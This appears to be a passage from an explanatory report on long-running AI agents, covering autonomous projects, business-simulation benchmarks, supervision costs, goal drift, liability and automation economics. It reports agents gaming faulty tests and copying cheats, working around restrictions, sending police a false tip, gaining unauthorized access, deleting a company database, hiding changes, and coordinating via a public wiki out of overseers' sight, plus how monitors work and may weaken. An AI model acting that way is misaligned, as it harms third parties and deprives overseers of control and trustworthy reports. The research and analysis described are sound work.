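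The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, and a human reviewer made at least one remark about the argument. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens of output but doesn't give a cost. At $50 per million tokens, for example, the output alone would cost $300,000.

The platform had checked each card separately, so the team rebuilt the entire proof as one project and ran two outside checking programs on it. One of them, nanoda, is a separate implementation of Lean's core. A second check is useful because the first checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a tiny, bogus proof of the same theorem pass in Lean. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

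The agents' proof is correct but badly organized. About two in five theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that the results were robust enough for others to build on. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from them, since the theorem already had a proof.

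*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a new attack on HAWK in 60 hours. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result.

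| Project | Run time | Agents | Cost | Human work during the run | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Close to a week | Hundreds, GPT-5.2 | Not disclosed | None, according to Cursor | A judge agent |
| C compiler | Two weeks | 16, Claude Opus 4.6 | Just under $20,000 | Carlini improved the tests | Test suites, real programs and GCC |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens, internal Anthropic model | Not disclosed | Occasional priorities and comments | Lean and two outside programs |
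| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | One researcher worked with the model | HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme |

### A startup for 500 simulated days

*CEO-Bench* (2026), a test from Princeton University, gives an agent a fictional software company with a million dollars and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large clients. It works by writing programs that query the company's databases and carry out its decisions. The score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if the balance falls below zero.

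Much of what the agent needs to know is hidden. It can't see how satisfied customers are or which advertising channel works best for each group, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and past sales. The agent pays costs immediately, but the resulting revenue may take weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products, customers become more demanding, and the economy grows and shrinks.

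The researchers ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. The table includes those three and GPT-5.5. In the June version of the study, GPT-5.5 finished with $21.3 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, but in the July revision it finished with only $33,000.

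| | Best final cash, June | Best final cash, July | Bankrupt runs, July | Model fees for the best run, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no model | $15.8 million | $15.8 million | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | $265 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | $153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | $348 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | $154 |

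Three models beat the program with fixed rules in the June figures, but none did in the July figures that replaced them. Such large changes are a reason not to read much into exact scores, as is the fact that the scores come from each model's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, for an average of $3.8 million if bankruptcy counts as zero. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt once, on about day 385, so a company could still fail after surviving for more than a year.

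The program with fixed rules keeps its prices constant, concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. This strategy is simple, but the comparison with agents favours it in two ways. The researchers tried 24 versions of the rules under the same conditions and reported the best. The program also chooses advertising channels from a table that the agents can't see, while an agent would have to pay to find out which channels work.

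Cash on the last day is also an odd measure of a company's health. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 but still came second among the models. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers even earlier. Claude Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week and kept revising its plans until late in the run. An owner who wanted the company to survive beyond day 500 would have much more reason to prefer Fable's result than the difference in cash alone.

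When the researchers shortened the test to 50 days and told the agents to maximize cash by then, every model they tested still finished below its starting balance, so length alone doesn't explain why agents find the test hard. The harness also affected the results. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own simple harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both agents acted less often in those products, perhaps because the products' instructions are written for programming.

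### Vending machines, a real shop and a village

The business in Vending-Bench 2 is easier to run than the one in CEO-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the average of five runs. *CEO-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average, and argues that the vending business rewards repetition because an agent that has found good suppliers and products can keep restocking. In Fable's best CEO-Bench run, the business first lost over a third of its money, then grew for more than a year.

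In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and The Decoder reports that it can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. CEO-Bench's fixed rules avoid this weakness. In a newer version of Vending-Bench, three agents ran competing machines and could e-mail one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents made price agreements and broke them, and that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance isn't comparable with Fable's because the competition changed the task.

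In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, also had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's office, with people stocking the shelves. The first version lost money in spring 2025, partly because employees talked the agent into discounts. In *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped little.

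The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, has operated in public since April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a chat room and work on a goal for a few hours a day. In the first project, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in roughly a month, and spectators could give them advice. The village has lasted much longer than any of its projects, and its organizers add new models over time, so its age doesn't show that one agent can pursue one goal for that long.

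### Does an outside check explain the difference?

Carlini argues that an autonomous agent needs a nearly perfect test of its work, because otherwise it will solve the wrong problem. Long runs may succeed when something outside the agent can reject bad output. The compiler project supports this, because the agents twice got stuck or started breaking things, and each time a better test helped them make progress again. The results were also better in the ways that were checked than in the ways that weren't. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, and the Fermat proof is valid but repetitive. Carlini's tests checked whether programs compiled and ran, and the compiler's output is mostly correct but slow.

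Such a check helps so much because the agent can keep trying until a proof passes. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of proving a lemma on each independent attempt. If Lean rejects every bad proof and the agent can try 30 times, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, compared with 10% if it had to submit its first attempt. Retrying like this works as long as failed attempts do no harm.

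But automatic checks weren't always enough. The first attempts at Fermat's theorem failed even though Lean could check those proofs too. The agents needed a shared record of the project before the checks could help them. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could, but then it reached limits too.

CEO-Bench is harder to explain this way, because the simulation does reject bad decisions. Customers cancel, cash runs out and the company goes bankrupt. This feedback comes from outside the agent, which can't argue it away, yet most agents still fail. A failed Lean proof takes up a few minutes and changes nothing else. In CEO-Bench, the rejection comes weeks after the decision, when a dozen other decisions might be to blame, and the agent can't go back and try again.

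So the existence of an outside check probably matters less than whether it is quick, identifies the faulty piece of work and allows another attempt. This would explain why Carlini's comparison with GCC helped, since the agents already knew that Linux didn't work and needed to know which file to fix. It would also explain the steady profits in Vending-Bench 2, where no program approves the agent's orders, but the agent can see from sales that it chose the wrong snacks and order something else next time.

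The evidence for this is thin. Companies choose which projects to publicize, and each of the projects above is a single success, although Anthropic did disclose the failed attempts at Fermat, whereas CEO-Bench reports every model's bankruptcies. The standards for success also differ. Many people were impressed by a browser that kind of worked, while an agent that multiplied a company's money by 12 counts as a failure against the fixed rules. Stronger models in the first group don't fully explain the difference, since the model that proved Fermat's theorem was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, a close relative of the model that went bankrupt on day 385.

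In the purchasing clerk's job, a program can reject a wrong invoice match immediately, but a bad choice of supplier may not become apparent for months. Her employer could find out sooner with a small trial order, but this takes time and not every supplier will accept one.

### Many agents for hours, or one for weeks?

A two-week project can consist of many much shorter agent sessions. The 16 compiler agents had at most 5,376 working hours between them and used nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted no more than about 2.7 hours. Each session began with an empty context, and the agent had to work out the state of the project from notes, code and test results. The Fermat agents produced about 200,000 tokens of output for each theorem they proved, which is a lot for one theorem but a tiny part of the six billion tokens in the run.

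The parts of these projects depended on one another, unlike the thousands of delivery notes that a hundred agents could divide among themselves. Structures outside the models, such as a shared store of code, a set of tests or a tree of theorems, mostly held the parts together. These runs show that many short sessions can produce a very large piece of work when someone has built such a structure. They are weaker evidence that one agent can keep track of a complicated situation for weeks. The best evidence for that is still Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day research run, in which the main agent resumed from its files 47 times while other sessions did much of the work.

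The simulated businesses come closer to one agent holding one role. In *CEO-Bench*, a single agent makes all the decisions. The harness clears its history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes, so it has to resume its own work about 70 times over 500 simulated days. However, the simulation moves forward only when the agent tells it to, so a run isn't the same as 500 days of real time. No supplier writes while the agent is busy, no approval expires overnight, and nobody updates the model halfway through.

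Extra agents would help the clerk's employer less than they helped these projects. Sixteen agents could clear a backlog of invoices in an afternoon, but they couldn't get a faster answer from a supplier who takes nine days to reply.

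## How much supervision does a long-running agent need?

In the earlier cost example, the purchasing agent saves the company money only if the manager spends less than about nine hours a week on it. If he had to follow every step, he would have to redo the clerk's thinking himself, and the agent would replace only her typing. OpenAI's researchers still have to supervise their agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

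### Approving actions, checking milestones or inspecting results

Suppose each of the agent's 60 daily items involves five actions that someone might want to check, such as an e-mail, an order or a change to a record. That makes 6,300 actions in a month of 21 working days. The manager could supervise them in any of these ways (the times are illustrative):

| | Manager's time per month | When he can catch a mistake | What he can miss |
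|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 35 hours, at 20 seconds each | Before it takes effect | A pattern spread over many actions |
| Check progress every Friday | 4 hours | Up to a week later | Mistakes that the agent's own notes repeat |
| Inspect the month-end result | 2 hours | Up to a month later | How the agent got the result |

Approving every action takes more than eight hours a week. In 20 seconds, a manager can see that an order looks normal but can't compare it with the quotes. Even a careful manager can miss a problem that no single action reveals. If the agent splits a $3,600 steel purchase into four orders of $900, each is below the $2,000 limit for requiring three quotes and looks fine by itself.

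On Friday he could see all four orders together, but the supplier may already have cut the steel. He would probably also rely on the agent's progress file, and if the agent has recorded there that B has shipped when B has only promised to, he will believe it too. By the end of the month, he may see only that spending fell by 6%, which might mean that the agent negotiated well or that it bought thinner steel.

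A company can combine these methods by having the manager approve only actions that are hard to reverse and read a random sample of the rest. If he checks one in twenty of the 6,300 actions, he reads 315, which takes about five hours at a minute each. If 1% of the actions are wrong, he has a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 63 mistakes. But if the agent makes a single disastrous mistake that month, he has only a 5% chance of seeing it.

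### Goal drift

Goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal, is hard to catch by checking single actions. Suppose a factory manager tells an agent to keep the production line supplied, and the finance office writes to it every few days about spending. The agent orders slightly fewer hinges each week. Every order looks reasonable, but after a month the factory has only two days' supply.

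Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested a similar conflict in a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent one goal, such as maximizing profit, while news articles and e-mails pushed it towards another, such as cutting carbon emissions. The messages contained no direct instruction to change its goal. Each run lasted 30 simulated quarters, and the researchers repeated it with 20 random seeds.

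The drift score compared the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without the pressure. An agent that normally put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its goal, but 60% under pressure, scored 0.2. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the agent was given a simple statement of its goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was lower emissions. Telling the agent to pursue its "one and only goal" and ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly.

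The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The purchasing agent, at 5,000 tokens an item, would use 100,000 tokens in a third of a day.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test models from 2025, with the older GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably. When the other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

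In a harder version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal for 32 steps and then switch back. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within the time allowed. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the stocks left over from the old goal. A purchasing agent could likewise start placing sensible orders but never cancel last week's bad ones.

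These results suggest that a long-running agent's own past can be a greater danger than outside pressure. But the trading tests used only ten runs per condition, and a smaller test in a simulated emergency room gave different results. The models tested are also at least about a year old, so an employer can't use the experiments to predict how far today's agents would drift in a month of ordinary work.

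### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also build up over a long run, because agents read and reuse earlier work. Suppose the purchasing software accepts any order with three quotes attached. One agent attaches an expired quote to a rush order, and the order goes through. The next agent that reads the record may see that this worked and do the same.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the plans before collecting the data. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

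| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats it saw, but other agents could still learn how to pass the test from rejected cheats in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated too.

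In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating didn't always last.

An agent working alone can also imitate its own past behavior. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, the agent cheated in 72 of 84 cases. A fresh context seems to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

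Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task contained a test that no honest solution could pass. Real work may offer fewer temptations to cheat. The results also depend heavily on the model. Most of the rates in the table come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude may behave differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

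### How long failures can go unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip.

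The Claude model that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip had instructions prohibiting purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic said (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

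Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. It had landed in spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but neither the sender nor the recipient of this tip noticed the error when it happened.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from finishing a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. Developers can't just train persistence away, because an agent that stopped at every obstacle couldn't work for a month. They have to teach agents to distinguish limits they should respect from problems they should solve.

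Anthropic took longer to find a more serious case, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In January, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems during a security test. The model's instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and the company found it only in August.

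Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. This wider search found no other cases as severe.

Outsiders found another case. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits the discovery to a report by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers reported that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months. They told Reuters that in late August they had discovered more than 15,000 edits by agents. OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

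Understanding what agents did takes time, even when people know where to look. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, mainly from one week, according to Redwood Research.

All these cases come from AI developers' own training, testing or internal use, where conditions differ from those in an office. A purchasing agent would have fewer opportunities to do harm, but its employer would have far fewer people and tools to detect any harm it did.

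### Can software do the watching?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks a model's actions during tests. If the model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. People then spend time only on the alerts.

The purchasing agent could have a similar monitor. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, the manager would get about three false alarms each working day. Checking them at five minutes each would take him a little over five hours a month, compared with 35 hours for approving every action. But the monitor would have to recognize a bad order, which is much harder than recognizing an unexpected internet connection.

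Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Developers often monitor a model by checking the reasoning it writes out as it works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers this reasoning less and less dependable as evidence of what a model intends. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people can have in monitoring.

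### Do newer models need less supervision?

Some measured failure rates have dropped sharply. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, gives a failure rate of 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement was smaller in coding tests where testers had written part of the model's output in advance. Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time in those tests, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. This fits the results on inherited drift, where a bad start was also much harder to resist than ordinary pressure.

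Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. If the purchasing agent did so in one of every 10,000 actions, it would get around a restriction about once every seven weeks. A company could tolerate that if the agent typically skipped a form, but not if it typically made an unauthorized payment.

Developers have also reduced some of the most alarming behaviour. Anthropic, for example, has reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Newer case studies describe subtler problems that a manager who inspects only the result could easily miss, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code.

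People are giving agents more freedom at work, too. Help Net Security reports that a growing number of OpenAI researchers run four or more agents at once. A researcher with four agents running can't follow every step they take. Between June and mid-August, the total working time of agents at OpenAI overtook that of its staff.

This change may reflect experience, since people who use agents often can learn which tasks to leave unsupervised. The heaviest users delegate far more than others, with researchers at the 90th percentile using over $7,000 worth of tokens a day, compared with just over $600 for the median user. But these figures don't separate the effect of experience from that of bigger budgets or larger experiments. They also show how much supervision people choose to give, which may be less than the agents need.

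### Who answers for an action nobody chose?

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent ran into an access problem during routine work and tried to fix it by itself. Nobody at PocketOS had decided to delete the database, but several parties had made the deletion possible, including whoever stored the access credentials and the companies that built the agent and its model.

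Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa infers that responsibility will fall on the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. But Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that the law has no clear answer for agents that break into other companies' systems. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but sees harder questions when people lose control of the agents they delegate to. An agent that orders the wrong hinges has done something much closer to an ordinary mistake than to a break-in.

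Companies often try to settle who is responsible for an agent by naming one employee as its owner. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this person may take the blame for a system she didn't design, can't fully inspect and had little power to stop. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and in 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. SmarterArticles also describes a proposal from a group at Harvard to assign liability to whoever actually controls the agent.

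In the kitchen-equipment company, the owner would be the manager. Suppose he types a ban on supplier X into a conversation, a summary leaves it out, and the agent orders steel from X. It's reasonable to hold him responsible for not adding X to the blocked list, and for how quickly he stops the agent once he knows. He can't explain the agent's choice as the clerk could explain her own. If the company wants to hold him responsible for every order as if he had placed it himself, it has to give him time to read them all.

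## When does automating tasks replace the worker?

A company can compare the agent's fees and the cost of a manager's time reading orders with the wages it hopes to save. For a single task, the comparison is simple algebra. It is harder for a whole job, because someone still has to do whatever the agent can't, and that may or may not be the person who has the job now.

### When delegating a task pays

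Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs a, checking the result costs r, and paying a person to do the whole task costs H. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the work from scratch. The average cost of delegating is then:

a + r + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when:

p > (a + r) / H

Suppose the task takes a person four hours at $120 an hour, so H is $480. An attempt costs $100 in fees, and checking it takes an hour, or $120. The agent has to succeed more than 46% of the time to save money. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated two- to four-hour tasks without help. With that success rate and these invented prices, the company would just break even on a four-hour task and would lose money on a two-hour task that cost as much to attempt and check.

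Letting the agent retry until it succeeds doesn't change the threshold, because the average cost becomes (a + r)/p, which is below H under the same condition. Retrying does increase the saving for an agent that already meets the threshold. At 60% success, the company saves $68 a task if a person takes over after one failure, and $113 if the agent keeps trying. But the retry calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and agents tend to fail the same tasks every time.

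The calculation so far assumes that the check catches every failure. If each delegated task also carries a 2% chance of an unnoticed error that costs $10,000, on top of the mistakes a person would have made, the average cost rises by $200 and the threshold rises from 46% to 87.5% (420/480). If that chance were above 2.6%, delegation would lose money even if the agent's work always passed the check. At 2%, cutting the agent's fees to zero would lower the threshold only to 67%, so better checking can save more than a cheaper model.

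Even capable people and machines miss errors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released AI-written mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

The agent also needs a higher success rate once the worker has left. One purchase order takes the clerk ten minutes, or about $4 of her wages. If the agent's $20,000 in yearly fees covers 60 items a day, each item costs about $1.33, plus $1 for a minute of the manager's time to check it. While the clerk is there to redo the failures, and has something useful to do with the time she saves, the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 58% of the time. After she leaves, the manager has to redo the failures, which takes ten minutes and costs $10 each. The agent must then succeed more than 83% of the time to cost less than she did. An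 agent that succeeds 70% of the time would therefore save the company money only if the clerk stayed.

### The part of the job that stays slow

Suppose agents speed up a share s of a worker's time by a factor of k and leave the rest alone. Her output can rise by at most:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The tasks an agent can't speed up limit how much a worker's output can rise, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If an agent makes nine-tenths of a 40-hour week ten times faster, those 36 hours shrink to 3.6 and the other four stay the same. The old week's work now takes 7.6 hours, so output can rise 5.3 times. The part that was a tenth of the job now fills over half of it. Even if the agent were infinitely fast, output would rise only tenfold. If checking the agent's work added two hours to the 7.6, the gain would fall from 5.3 times to 4.2.

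Software offers a rough test. If developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, as studies cited by Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, instant coding would raise output by between 10% and 156%. They also cite a GitHub study that found eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Those figures fit the same calculation if coding took 26% of developers' time and became eight times faster, although eight times as many lines doesn't necessarily mean that coding was eight times faster.

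What happens to the 32 hours that the worker no longer needs depends on demand. Assume that the price of the work falls as much as the human time it takes, and ignore the agent's fees. With a constant elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%), the result is:

| Elasticity of demand | Output | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 19% of the old total |
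| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 44% of the old total |
| 1 | 5.3 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 12 times | 2.3 times |

Cheaper ordering doesn't make a company need more hinges, so purchasing is probably near the top of this table. At a company with five clerks, the work would take 38 hours a week, so one clerk could do it. Software may be further down the table, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think cheaper software could even create work for engineers.

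The kitchen-equipment company has only one clerk. It could let her go and give the remaining 7.6 hours of work to the manager, or keep her to do things that nobody had time for, such as negotiating better prices and vetting more suppliers. Keeping her would change her job. She was hired for her accuracy with invoices but would now spend much of the week negotiating with suppliers by phone, which she might not be good at.

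The number of tasks an agent could do is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure to AI, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages.

### When task qualities multiply

Amdahl's law counts hours and ignores quality. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which one badly done task can ruin everything else. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the output is the product of the qualities of the n tasks behind it:

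Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks at 99% quality, output is worth 90% of its maximum. If one task drops to 50% and the other nine stay at 99%, output falls to 46%. Improving one task is therefore worth more when the others go well. The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

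*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. She has a fixed number of hours to divide among her tasks, so when a machine takes one over, she can spend more time on each of the others and do them better.

An example much simpler than theirs shows how strong this effect can be. A worker divides her week equally among four tasks. The quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it, and a quarter of a week gives a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities. A machine can do any of the tasks with quality m. If it does one, she has a third of a week for each of the other three, so their quality rises to 4/3 and output is m × (4/3)³, or about 2.37m.

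| Tasks the machine does | Output | Machine quality at which the latest handover raises output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2.37m | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4m² | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4m³ | 1 |
| 4 | m⁴ | 4 |

When a worker hands her tasks to a machine one at a time, each handover makes her harder to replace in the tasks she keeps. Handing over the first task makes sense even if the machine is less than half as good at it as she was. For the last task, the machine has to be about four times as good as she originally was, because she now spends her whole week on work that used to take a quarter of it.

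Most of this protection comes from the assumption that more time means better work. If quality grows only with the square root of time, the machine needs a quality of 2 to take over the last task. If extra time doesn't help at all, the machine needs a quality of 1, and even less once the employer counts the wage saved. A clerk who spends a whole day preparing for a negotiation may get a better price, but spending a whole day reading an invoice won't make the match any more correct.

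In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm can't decide whether to automate each task separately, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. The firm may have to automate several at once, even if machines improve gradually. A worker's income can rise while machines take over part of her job, because the tasks she keeps become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up each task's risk of automation overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

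The second conclusion means that automation can come in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also finds such jumps, but for a different reason: the gain from automating one step depends on whether neighbouring steps can be automated with it as a single block. For example, suppose the earlier $480 task consists of four steps that each cost $120 by hand and $25 by agent, and a check costs $120 whether it covers one step or all four. Delegating a single step never saves money, because an attempt and a check cost $145. Delegating all four with one check at the end saves money once each step succeeds 82% of the time. The company therefore goes from delegating nothing to delegating the whole task as agents' success rate per step rises from 80% to 85%.

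The O-ring model describes a job well to the extent that its tasks multiply, meaning that doing one badly lowers the value of the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks this is true of most real production, and gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. It is true of a single purchase, since the right hinges at the right price are useless if they arrive a month late. The model fits the clerk's whole job less well, because a sloppy month-end report doesn't spoil the orders. Her employer could give the report to an agent and the disputes to the finance office, and neither would be done much worse.

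### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, study a milder form of dependence on the scale of industries and countries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the quantities produced in n tasks, Y₁ to Yₙ, like this:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If all tasks but one produced infinite amounts, total output would equal the output of that one task, which they call a weak link.

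The choice of σ matters a great deal. Take ten tasks that start out with equal output, and leave the tenth unchanged while the other nine grow:

| | Nine tasks produce ten times as much | Nine tasks produce without limit |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | Total output rises 5.3 times | Total output rises 10 times |
| σ = 2 | Total output rises 8.7 times | Total output rises without limit |

Moving the freed workers to the tenth task would raise the figures for σ = 0.5, but those figures would stay finite as long as that task needs people.

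In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does more of it per dollar than a worker. At that point the two cost the same, so the firm gains nothing immediately. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the US data. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines they already used had kept improving.

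Jones and Tonetti then simulate future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI leads the whole economy to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Their paper is a draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

This result depends mostly on the assumed values of σ and the historical pace of automation. With σ below 1, the tasks that people still do hold back everything else, and the pace of automation determines how long that lasts. To measure that pace, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in which year, a method they themselves call "heroic". They also assume that the set of tasks is fixed and that no task ever goes back from machines to people.

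*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) sides with the optimists and argues that growth will be less constrained than Jones expects. In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30%.

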